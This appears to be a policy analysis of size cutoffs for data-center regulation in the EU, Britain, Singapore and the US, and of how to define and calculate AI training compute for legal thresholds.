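Warner's bill has a similar gap, but only in its reporting half. That half borrows its definition from a 2007 energy law, which describes a data center as a facility that may be a free-standing structure or part of a larger one. The other half would end a tax break, faster depreciation, for AI data centers, and its definition expressly includes a "group of such structures". Two neighboring 15 MW buildings with the same owner could therefore be counted as a group and lose the tax break, but not have to report because each is too small on its own.

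NERC's draft adds up the load at a single point of interconnection, the place where a site joins the grid, so ten halls behind one substation count as one load. This suits a grid operator, which would be affected if all ten switched off together. It would suit a cybersecurity regulator less well, because halls that share a substation may have different operators and separate networks. For most reporting laws, it makes more sense to add together the buildings that one operator runs on the same or adjoining land. This also makes it harder to stay below the cutoff by splitting a site on paper.

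### Existing and planned sites

In the EU, data center operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year, so a data center that opens in early January 2027 doesn't have to submit its first report until May 2028, about 16 months later. That delay would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to know where someone could soon train a very large AI model, though it hardly matters for statistics.

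Warner's bill would require the operator of a new data center to disclose its expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. This deadline creates another problem with the term "power demand". A company might build a 40 MW site but expect to draw only 8 MW in its first year while customers move in. If the term refers to capacity, the company must file before it opens. If it refers to actual use, the site is covered only after its use grows, long after the deadline for advance notice.

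An authority that wants advance notice has little choice but to use a rated or contracted figure, because six months before opening, a building may contain no servers to add up and its meter reads almost nothing. A law should also say which event starts the reporting period, such as planning permission, the application for a grid connection, or the day the power comes on. The grid application is often the earliest reliable sign of a project, but companies apply for more connections than they intend to use. To address this, Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to disclose whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in the state.

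A 10 MW reporting cutoff could apply to the greatest IT load that a site's power and cooling systems can support at their intended level of redundancy, counting every building under the same operator and any phase under construction.

### One cutoff or several

Singapore sets different cutoffs for different duties. At 3 MW a data center needs a licence that will limit its PUE, though officials haven't chosen the limit yet. At 10 MW it needs another licence, under which it must secure its premises and networks, prepare for disasters and notify the authorities of cyberattacks and outages. It makes sense for the efficiency cutoff to be lower. A dozen 4 MW buildings together waste as much energy as one of 48 MW, so an efficiency rule has to reach medium-sized sites. The security and outage rules can start at a larger size because outages at separate sites don't add up in the same way unless the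 sites fail together.

Singapore's resilience licence uses a different test for cloud companies, an average of S$100 million in annual revenue from local users over three years. Revenue is also a crude measure, but it tracks how much people depend on a service more closely than megawatts do, because a cloud company could be very important to Singapore while renting only a few halls in other firms' buildings.

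The EU has a similar second tier. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, the parent law of the reporting regulation, requires data centers above 1 MW to use their waste heat where feasible. The 1 MW threshold is based on total energy input, while the 500 kW reporting threshold is based on IT load, so operators have to do two different calculations. A second tier is much easier to comply with if it uses the same quantity as the first.

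Britain's two cutoffs differ in kind from Singapore's, because they impose identical duties and depend on whom the data center serves.

### The reasons behind the numbers

The texts give no reason for most of these cutoffs. The European Commission mentions a study that identified what the reporting rules should cover, but its regulation doesn't explain why the cutoff is 500 kW. Warner's bill has no findings or preamble that might justify 25 MW. In Singapore, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said data centers need regulation because land, power and water are scarce and one failure can disrupt many services at once, but Lee reports no argument for the 3 MW or 10 MW cutoff.

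Britain did publish its reasoning, in a government impact assessment among the UK Parliament's papers on the bill. The assessment compares the chosen cutoffs, 1 MW and 10 MW, with lower ones of 0.5 MW and 5 MW and with no cutoff. Officials preferred 1 MW because it covers roughly four in five of the known data centers that serve other organizations, but leaves out the smallest ones and facilities such as office server rooms. They rejected the lower cutoffs as too burdensome for small firms and stricter than the EU's approach to cybersecurity, and "key stakeholders" had also called them heavy-handed.

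The point about server rooms is weak. A server room in a company's office normally serves only that company, so under the lower pair it would face the 5 MW cutoff, not the 0.5 MW one. Office server rooms don't reach 5 MW, and even 0.5 MW is enough to power about 100 racks at 5 kW each. A reporting rule with no cutoff would cover server rooms, which is a reason to have one but does little to show where to set it.

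The cost to small operators is a better argument, since the British duties go well beyond reporting. For the same reason, 1 MW is not a precedent for a law that only requires reports. Industry representatives told officials in late 2024 that they were broadly content with the proposal, which shows that companies find 1 MW acceptable but not that the risk begins there.

The same bill has a much firmer basis for its 300 MW threshold for regulating "large load controllers", companies that can remotely switch customers' appliances on and off. Officials worked out that figure with the National Energy System Operator, which keeps Britain's grid in balance. The operator advised that when the grid is less resilient, for example at times of low demand, a sudden 300 MW fall in consumption could affect its stability. Officials can check this figure and revise it if the grid changes.

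Nobody could derive 1 MW of IT load in this way, because no amount of power marks the point at which a data center's failure becomes serious for its customers. For that kind of cutoff, a government can probably do no better than what the British assessment attempted, which was to compare several candidates, describe who falls between them, and explain why the extra reports aren't worth the cost. If the concern is the grid, the 300 MW argument applies directly, since a data center of that size could cause the same disturbance by switching off at a bad moment.

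### Why Britain treats in-house sites differently

The bill's 10 MW cutoff applies to services provided on an "enterprise basis", which means, according to the UK Parliament's memorandum, that they serve only the operator's own undertaking. A supermarket chain that runs its tills and stock systems from its own 6 MW data center would be exempt, but a landlord that rents out 6 MW of space to forty businesses would not.

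According to the impact assessment, in-house sites should have the higher threshold because they serve a single organization and often have "robust internal governance". Gowling WLG gives a version of the first reason, that disruption at a smaller enterprise is less likely to affect services many people rely on. This is fairly convincing for the supermarket. A company that neglects its own data center suffers most of the damage itself, so it already has a reason to protect it. If the landlord's building fails, however, forty businesses stop, and none of them controls the building's security.

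These arguments support a higher cutoff, but the assessment doesn't explain why it should be ten times higher. The rejected alternative used the same ratio, 0.5 MW to 5 MW, so officials never compared a tenfold difference with a threefold or twentyfold one. They also give no figures comparing outages at in-house sites with outages elsewhere.

The reasoning also wrongly assumes that an organization which serves only itself affects few outsiders. In the main case study in the UK government's factsheet, two data centers serving an NHS trust failed during a heatwave in July 2022, and most clinical systems went down at three hospitals. The trust, Guy's and St Thomas' in London, ran both sites itself, so the cutoff for them would be 10 MW, which a pair of hospital data centers is very unlikely to reach. Existing British regulations cover health services and may give the trust security duties, but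 the new rules for data centers would probably not cover the failure that the government uses to justify them.

The exemption could also matter for AI. A developer that trains models for itself in its own 8 MW data center would plausibly count as an enterprise operator. If it then used the same machines to answer paying customers' questions, it would arguably be serving others, and the 1 MW cutoff might apply. A law aimed at AI training would have no reason to make this distinction, because training a model in-house doesn't make it less capable.

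A drafter who copies the higher cutoff for in-house data centers needs to say how much outside use, if any, is allowed. The EU regulation and the British factsheet both require that the site's sole purpose be to serve its owner. Taken literally, that requirement would deny the higher cutoff to a bank that lets one outside firm keep a single rack in its 6 MW data center. It is unclear whether a company that hosts its subsidiary's servers would also lose the higher cutoff.

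### Small sites that matter

When a House of Commons committee examined the bill on February 5, 2026, the MP Alison Griffiths accepted that capacity is attractive because it is measurable, but objected that "capacity is not the same as criticality" (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). A large data center that exists as a backup may pose less risk than a small one on which many services depend. In her view, how officials apply the threshold will matter more than the number.

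The minister, Kanishka Narayan, largely agreed. According to Hansard, he described capacity as a proxy and assured her that if a data center falls below the cutoff but supplies an essential service, the bill's provisions on critical suppliers would cover it "in part". Those provisions let regulators designate individual companies whose failure would harm essential services, including small firms that were previously exempt.

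Designation is a sensible backstop, but it has some large gaps. It works only for sites that supply a service the law already regulates. The regulator must also know that the site exists, and operators below the cutoff have no duty to identify themselves. In its impact assessment, the government rejected relying on designation alone because that would make regulation inconsistent and leave vulnerabilities. According to Hansard, the opposition's spokesperson said that businesses that might become critical suppliers can't tell what they will have to do, because so much of the detail will come in later regulations.

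An easy improvement would be for the regulator to ask the hospitals, banks and water companies already covered by the law to list the data centers they depend on. It could then find a critical 600 kW site through the site's customers, without making every 600 kW site report.

All this is still a proposal. The UK Parliament's record shows that the bill passed the Commons on June 16, 2026, and went through committee in the House of Lords in early September. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government was proposing an amendment on October 19. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* places the bill at report stage in the Lords, with further votes to come. The bill appears not to have received Royal Assent, the formal approval that would make it law. Even after assent, the data center rules will take effect only when ministers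 make further regulations, and the government intends the cutoffs to be adjustable.

### Higher cutoffs for the American grid

NERC's April draft would create a new category, the "computational load entity", which would make it possible to write standards that bind data centers themselves. According to Steptoe, a site qualifies if it has a connected load of at least 20 MW at a single point of interconnection, at 60 kilovolts or more, and at least 1 MW of that load is IT equipment.

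The 1 MW threshold for IT equipment determines what kind of customer is covered, and the larger threshold determines how big it must be. As worded, the definition doesn't require computers to make up much of the load. A steelworks that draws 60 MW would seem to qualify as a computational load if it had 1.2 MW of servers, only 2 percent of its demand. NERC could avoid this by requiring that IT equipment account for most of the load, or by raising the 1 MW threshold.

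The voltage condition is meant to capture the largest customers, which take power at high voltage, close to the transmission system, where a sudden change spreads further. Small customers connect to low-voltage local networks. A 25 MW data center on a 34-kilovolt line would also fall outside the definition. NERC already uses 20 megavolt-amperes and 60 kilovolts to decide which smaller wind, solar and battery plants must register, so the draft probably takes its numbers from there.

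A NERC working group explained why such customers worry grid operators. Their demand can swing enough to exhaust the reserves that keep supply and demand in balance. If they switch off without warning, the voltage can rise and force nearby power plants or other customers to disconnect, which worsens the disturbance. The group observed that several 100 MW loads may have less effect than one 500 MW load and may need different treatment. This supports using tiers, which the 20 MW draft doesn't do.

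The working group wants registered data centers to follow grid operators' instructions, train staff and keep running through brief disturbances. Steptoe estimates that a company found responsible for breaking a standard meant to prevent an event like the 1,500 MW loss of July 2024 would face a $17.5 million penalty under federal guidelines. Because registration could bring these duties and penalties, it makes sense for the cutoff to be far above the EU's.

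Other American authorities have used cutoffs of 20 MW and higher. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting loads of more than 20 MW directly to the transmission network. Texas chose 75 MW in Senate Bill 6 but allowed its utility commission to set a lower figure. Customers above the Texas cutoff must disclose duplicate requests and information about their backup generators, which grid operators may call on in an emergency.

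Comparing these with the cutoffs on IT load requires subtracting the power used for cooling. At a PUE of 1.36, NERC's 20 MW corresponds to about 14.7 MW of IT load and Texas's 75 MW to about 55 MW. A data center's IT load could therefore be five times Britain's cutoff for in-house sites, or fifty times its cutoff for other sites, and still be below the Texas cutoff.

The average site in the Virginia event, at roughly 25 MW, would be far below the Texas cutoff but above NERC's if it connected at a high enough voltage. The Texas cutoff is better suited to deciding which new projects need a detailed engineering study before they connect.

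## Counting the data centers a cutoff captures

Before choosing a cutoff, an official with even a rough list of a country's data centers can estimate how many would have to report and how much of the country's computing they would account for. A small share of the data centers can account for a large share of the computing, because a few are far larger than the rest.

### The coverage curve

The official first lists the sites by size. For any possible cutoff, the calculation is then:

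share of sites = number of sites at or above the cutoff ÷ number of all sites

share of power = power of sites at or above the cutoff ÷ power of all sites

The coverage curve plots the share of data centers and the share of total IT load covered at a range of cutoffs. For example, a small country might have ten data centers with IT loads of 60, 20, 8, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 MW, or 100 MW in total. A 10 MW cutoff covers two of the ten sites but 80 percent of the load. Lowering it to 5 MW adds one site and raises the share of load to 88 percent. A 1 MW cutoff requires reports for eight sites, but the five additional sites add only 11 percentage points of load.

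Governments rarely know the size of every site, but they may know how many sites fall into each size class. They can use those counts to put an upper limit on the IT load a cutoff misses, because each missed site is smaller than the cutoff. If 200 sites are below 1 MW, a 1 MW cutoff misses less than 200 MW in total.

The share of power is the measure to use for energy statistics, or for finding sites that could host a large training run. It is a poor guide for a resilience law, because small sites can also be critical.

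### What a 10 MW cutoff would have kept in the EU

The EU's first round of reporting, which covered 2023, provides enough data to estimate roughly how many data centers a given cutoff would capture. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, covers 770 sites with a total of 3,739 MW of installed IT power. It sorts 698 of them into size classes: 101 sites from 100 to 500 kW, 140 from 500 kW to 1 MW, 185 from 1 to 2 MW, 217 from 2 to 10 MW, and 55 "very large" sites above 10 MW.

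It doesn't break down the power by class, but the class limits put bounds on it. Take a 2 MW cutoff. The 426 smaller sites could together hold at most

101 × 0.5 + 140 × 1 + 185 × 2 ≈ 560 MW

which is 15 percent of the total. If every site were at the bottom of its class, they would hold 265 MW, or 7 percent. The cutoff therefore keeps between 85 and 93 percent of the power. The same method gives the rest of the table.

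| Cutoff | Sites kept | Share of sites | Share of installed IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW | 597 | 86% | About 99% |
| 1 MW | 457 | 65% | 95–98% |
| 2 MW | 272 | 39% | 85–93% |
| 10 MW | 55 | 8% | 45–80% |

Raising the EU's cutoff from 500 kW to 1 MW would have exempted 140 operators from reporting and excluded less than 4 percent of the power. Raising it to 2 MW would have exempted another 185 operators and excluded a further 5 to 10 percent.

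The 10 MW row is much less certain, because a site in the class below could have 2 MW or nearly 10. The EU totals alone allow anything from 27 to 81 percent. National figures narrow the range. Belgium, for example, reported 236 MW, and only one of its sites is above 10 MW. The 14 smaller sites with a known size can't have more than 61 MW between them, so the large one must have at least 175 MW, or 74 percent of the Belgian total. Repeating this for each country and adding up the results gives 45 to 80 percent for the EU.

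The PUE figures offer a second way in. The European Commission weights its averages by electricity use, and they come to 1.21 for sites above 10 MW and 1.36 for all sites. The smaller classes range from 1.47 to 1.64. Most of their electricity probably goes to the 2–10 MW class, which has the 1.47, so 1.50 is a reasonable guess for all of them together. If *s* is the share of electricity that the largest sites use, then

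1.21 × *s* + 1.50 × (1 − *s*) = 1.36

and *s* is about 0.48. A 10 MW cutoff would have kept about 8 percent of the sites and roughly half of the electricity use.

It would also have distorted the statistics, because large sites are more efficient. A government with data only from those sites would have put the average PUE at 1.21 and concluded that European data centers waste much less energy than they do.

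These estimates depend on the accuracy of the reported data. The size classes leave out 72 sites, mostly because their operators didn't disclose the installed power. France accounts for 35 percent of the EU's reported power, but its sites drew an average of 276 MW, only 21 percent of their 1,311 MW of installed IT power, compared with 56 percent in Germany. French data centers may be unusually empty, or some power figures may have been entered in the wrong unit. Without France, the range for a 10 MW cutoff is 41 to 75 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the French data.

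The same document's average installed power of 17 MW per site is more clearly wrong, because it implies a total above 12,000 MW, more than three times the published total. The median of 1.3 MW is more plausible. The study's checks for implausible values, such as more operating hours than there are in a year, flagged about a quarter of the sites.

The Belgian calculation also shows that published tables can reveal data about a single site. To keep returns confidential, the Commission withholds efficiency averages that cover fewer than three sites. Yet anyone can work out from the national tables that one Belgian data center has between 175 and 221 MW of IT equipment. Authorities that publish size classes should combine any class that has only one or two sites with another class.

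### Sites covered and sites that report

About 36 percent of eligible data centers took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That figure comes from dividing 770 reports by an estimated 2,199 data centers, and both numbers include sites below the cutoff, so it doesn't show that almost two-thirds of operators broke the law. Only 608 of the reporting sites were above 500 kW. Some of the others reported voluntarily, and some had to because German law sets a lower threshold of 300 kW.

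Nobody can calculate the real compliance rate because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 data centers were above 500 kW. The 2,199 figure is also doubtful, since it relies mainly on Data Center Map, an online directory that operators join voluntarily and that mostly lists colocation sites. A bank with its own server hall has no space to sell, so it has little reason to join. EUDCA counted almost 9,000 in-house data centers of at least 50 kW in Europe, though most are small. The European Commission's counts for Germany also differ, with 456 data centers in one table and 529 in another that uses a different directory.

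Comparing power avoids the problem of counting tiny sites. Operators reported 3.7 gigawatts for 2023, which is 31 percent of the 12 gigawatts of capacity that Reuters' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives for EU data centers in 2025. But operators built a good deal in the two years between, and the 12-gigawatt figure may measure capacity differently. The reports probably covered more than a third of the power that existed in 2023, though it's hard to say how much more.

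The reporting rate varied greatly between countries. Operators reported on 73 percent of the estimated number of sites in Germany, 50 percent in France, 15 percent in Ireland and 7 percent in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data, although EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive* page explains that operators had to report even where the government hadn't put the directive into national law.

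National governments caused part of the gap. An Irish data center reports to the Irish authorities, who pass the data on to the Commission, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data, and Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline. An operator in one of these countries could have complied with the law and still been missing from the EU database for months. Other operators had trouble uploading returns for many sites at once.

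Colocation operators also had difficulty because they needed data from their tenants. Contracts may forbid sharing it, and tenants don't all record the same things. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, told the Commission that collecting tenants' computing and traffic figures had proved "unworkable". It also pointed out that tenants measure the capacity of ordinary servers and AI servers in different units, so an operator can't simply add the figures together.

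This explains incomplete forms better than missing ones, because an operator that knows nothing about its tenants' servers could still have reported its own address and electricity use. Of the sites that reported, 97 percent gave a valid figure for total energy use, but only 73 percent gave one for the temperature of their waste heat. A short set of mandatory questions, with the harder ones left for later, would probably have brought in more reports.

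Some American lawmakers would rather rely on fines. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would fine companies up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for submitting incomplete or misleading information (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Fines give known operators a strong reason to file, but they do much less about sites the authority doesn't know about.

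### The proposed American survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has now proposed a cutoff for the national survey that it promised after its pilots. On November 27, 2026, it published plans for Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, which would go every year to data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents, who would spend 12,200 hours on the form at a cost of $1,158,268. For each one, that works out as

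12,200 hours ÷ 1,400 ≈ 8.7 hours

$1,158,268 ÷ 1,400 ≈ $827

so the form would take one employee about a day. EIA's annual survey of factories, also proposed in 2026, would be much quicker. By the figures in PRIA's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey*, 4,500 manufacturers would spend 8,484 hours on about 60 questions, or just under two hours each.

Even so, $827 is small next to a data center's electricity bill. A site that draws a steady 1 MW uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $700,000 at an assumed price of 8 cents each. Abolishing the survey would save the whole industry less than $1.2 million a year. The burden on companies is therefore a weak argument for a cutoff above 1 MW.

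That estimate could be too low, because EIA hasn't published its questions and the form might ask for the kind of tenant data that European operators couldn't get. The estimate also covers only the companies' time. If a quarter of the American returns contained implausible values, as in Europe, EIA's staff would have about 350 returns to query.

EIA didn't say in the notice whether filing will be mandatory. It probably will be, since EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that it planned a mandatory survey. The form still needs approval from the White House budget office. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. EIA intends to run the survey later that year and publish only aggregate figures.

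To test collection methods as well as questions, EIA (2026) used web forms in two of the three pilot regions and in-person interviews in the third. It asked each company about at least one data center, so a company with 20 sites could take part by describing only one. That is enough to test the questions but not to produce a national total. EIA planned a second round of pilots and expected to finish both rounds by the end of September.

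EIA had good reason to go slowly. In 2024 it used emergency powers to start a survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers also consume a lot of power, and halted it after two mining companies sued. The companies claimed the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In its *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024), EIA was still asking the public whether the survey was necessary and whether its burden estimate was right. With Form EIA-872, the comments come before the survey, which should make a similar lawsuit harder to win.

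It is less clear whether 1,400 is the right number of respondents. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives a general estimate of about 5,000 US data centers, so the survey would reach about 28 percent of them. Among the European sites with a known size, 65 percent were at or above 1 MW, although that sample leaves out most small sites. Campuses could explain part of the difference. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says EIA's definition includes groups of buildings that share power and cooling, so ten buildings on one campus might file a single return. The directories behind the 5,000 estimate may also list many small server rooms. But EIA may not know about some of the sites its cutoff would cover.

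### Estimates for Britain and Singapore

The impact assessment for Britain's cybersecurity bill estimates that the bill would cover 182 data centers that serve other organizations, run by 64 operators. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that reviews such assessments, criticized the basis for the estimate. If the 182 are the "four in five" known sites that officials say are above 1 MW, only about 45 known sites are below it. The share above 1 MW may be high partly because the list of known sites misses small ones.

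The regulator's workload depends as much on the number of operators as on the number of sites. Ofcom would have to write to 64 companies, which average nearly three sites each. A company can send details of all its sites together, but Ofcom would still have to consider the risks at each site.

About 47 of Singapore's 70 data centers, or two-thirds, will need a licence, even though the lower cutoff is 3 MW. In the EU data, only 39 percent of sites reach 2 MW, so Singapore's data centers must be considerably larger on average. A cutoff that covers most sites in a city-state with little land could miss most of them in a country with hundreds of small regional operators, so a government should check another country's cutoff against its own sites before adopting it.

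Singapore also has the easiest counting job of these governments. Officials could plausibly visit all 70 sites, which nobody could do for several thousand.

### How to count sites without a list

Commercial directories are the usual starting point. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that private firms hold data sets with direct or indirect information on data centers. The directories are quick to use but, like Data Center Map, tend to miss in-house sites, whose owners don't need the publicity.

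Another way to count data centers is to locate the buildings. Harvard-led researchers collected the locations and footprints of 403 American "hyperscale" (warehouse-sized) data centers and estimated from their power capacity that they use 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 23 MW each. Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* shows how much such a count can miss. In Virginia, the study found 142 sites that used about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state, whereas the utility Dominion estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia business sold. The two percentages have different denominators, and Dominion's territory may have more data centers than the rest of Virginia, but the study also left out smaller sites and any that the researchers couldn't verify.

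Utilities have better information because they meter and bill every site on the grid. But their reports to the government usually sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, which groups data centers with shops and offices. Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026 that would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of utilities, according to 商傳媒. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. The register will help grid planners, but it will leave out the many sites between 1 and 50 MW that a survey with a 1 MW cutoff needs to count.

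A utility knows how much power a customer draws but not how much of it goes to computers, and a site that runs on its own gas turbines may not be a customer. Utilities could give the authority the addresses of all customers above, say, 1 MW whose demand barely falls at night. Officials would then have to separate data centers from cold stores and chemical plants, perhaps by sending each site a one-page questionnaire.

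Two incomplete lists can also show how many sites are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that a directory lists 300 data centers, the utilities identify 200, and 150 appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) The directory contains 150 of the utilities' 200 sites, or 75 percent. If it also contains 75 percent of all other sites, the total is

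300 ÷ 0.75 = 400

The two lists together name 350 different sites, so about 50 are on neither. The estimate is valid only if appearing on one list doesn't make a site more likely to appear on the other. In practice, a huge colocation campus will be on both and a company's own 1 MW server hall may be on neither, which makes the estimated total too low. Calculating separately for each size class, and for in-house and colocation sites, reduces the error. An authority could use the result to judge whether it is missing a few sites or half of them, and how much to spend on finding them.

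Texas shows that response rates can be high when the authority knows whom to ask. On the governor's orders, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data center projects. It got answers for 95 percent of the projects despite the questionnaire's length, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT presumably had a fairly complete list because large projects have to apply for a grid connection, and developers waiting for one have a strong reason to cooperate.

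ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential. When it later asked projects for permission to publish their answers, only six had agreed by December 3. ERCOT thinks some developers were worried about revealing exact locations, and it has offered to name only the county.

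## Choosing and defining a training compute cutoff

Developers have to calculate the number of operations in a training run, because no instrument counts them the way a meter measures a data center's electricity use. Two honest developers can get different totals for the same model, so a law with a cutoff of 10^25 operations also has to define which operations count.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

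One method starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction. That takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

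training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × training time

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because the company published so many details about it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives

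6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. If they ran for 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization (both figures are assumptions), the second method gives

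16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (6.48 × 10^6) ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results are about 10 percent apart, but the second depends heavily on the utilization figure. Utilization for language models is typically between 20 and 60 percent, which would put the second result anywhere from 2.1 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^25. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates can't narrow that range much.

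Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. The short formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra amount that long texts require. For Llama 3.1, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent more than the short formula.

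They recommend that developers report both figures so that officials can check one against the other. This check is weaker when developers measure utilization in the usual way, by comparing the number of tokens a system processes per second with the most it could process at full speed. That calculation already uses the model's size and the number of tokens, so the second method will more or less reproduce the first. For an independent check, the utilization figure has to come from the chips' activity records.

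The short formula can also give a badly wrong result for models that aren't dense. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct figure, based on the 40 billion active parameters, is 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's cutoff. Counting all 600 billion gives 5.4 × 10^25, well above it.

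The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of two, at most one can be within the margin.

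Erben and colleagues would average the two estimates, but their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so with a cutoff of 10^25, the choice of mean would determine whether the developer has to notify. Few models will be that close to the cutoff, but it would still be simpler for a law to make one estimation method decisive and use the other only as a check.

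### What to count

The AI Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as the computing used to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. For the 10^25 cutoff, the European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For its lower cutoff of 10^23, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test than the general rule, under which an operation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

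| Computing | European Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Count, including discarded data | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Leave out | Leave out |
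| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train this one | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging several trained models | Count the training of all of them | Count any shared base once, then add the rest |
| Lower-precision operations | Count each as one | Count each as one |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has a much shorter rule. The compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or merged models, so a developer near the cutoff would have to decide whether those count.

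**Failed runs and experiments.** Suppose a developer abandons a training run after 4 × 10^24 operations, starts again and completes a second run with 7 × 10^24. If it discards the first model and keeps only the lessons, the total under the European Commission's approach should be 7 × 10^24. If it uses the first model's parameters as the starting point for the second, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. The distinction makes sense because the finished model contains the earlier work only in the second case. The developer therefore can't take the total from its computing bill, which covers both runs either way.

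If experiments are left out, the compute a company uses to find better training methods won't appear in any model's total, and that amount may be large. A government that wants to know how much AI research a company does should ask for its experimental compute separately. Adding it to a model's training compute would give two identical models different totals if one team needed more attempts.

In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can go into generating the model's attempts at a task rather than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself. It took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only the training step would count less than 0.2 percent of the operations.

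Post-training used to take little compute, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on it, mainly to improve the model's reasoning. This makes one of Erben and colleagues' proposals look risky. To reduce paperwork, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the authority asks about them. If a developer used 8.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning would be 19 percent of that total and so qualify for the exemption, but without it the model would fall below the cutoff.

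**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, but the amounts add up. If a dense model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, that takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

or 40 percent of the EU cutoff. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count all 100.

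Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that could train any model, partly because it is hard to audit a data set for the parts a model wrote. They concede that the AI Act's preamble favors counting it. The Commission had little choice but to follow the preamble, but its rule will be hard to apply to purchased data. A developer that buys a private data set has to include the compute used to generate it, and only the seller may know that figure. A contract could require the seller to provide it.

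**Merged models.** A developer can also build one large model out of several smaller ones. If it combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 operations to train, the Commission's rule counts the total, 2 × 10^25. If the result is a mixture-of-experts model rather than an ordinary merger, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 2 × 10^24. They argue that combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have, but admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

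Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits, roughly doubles the speed of a chip such as the H100. Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, makes sense because precision has only a small effect on how capable a model is for a given number of operations. But the hardware method requires the chip's peak speed for the format actually used. Using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would give about half the true number of operations.

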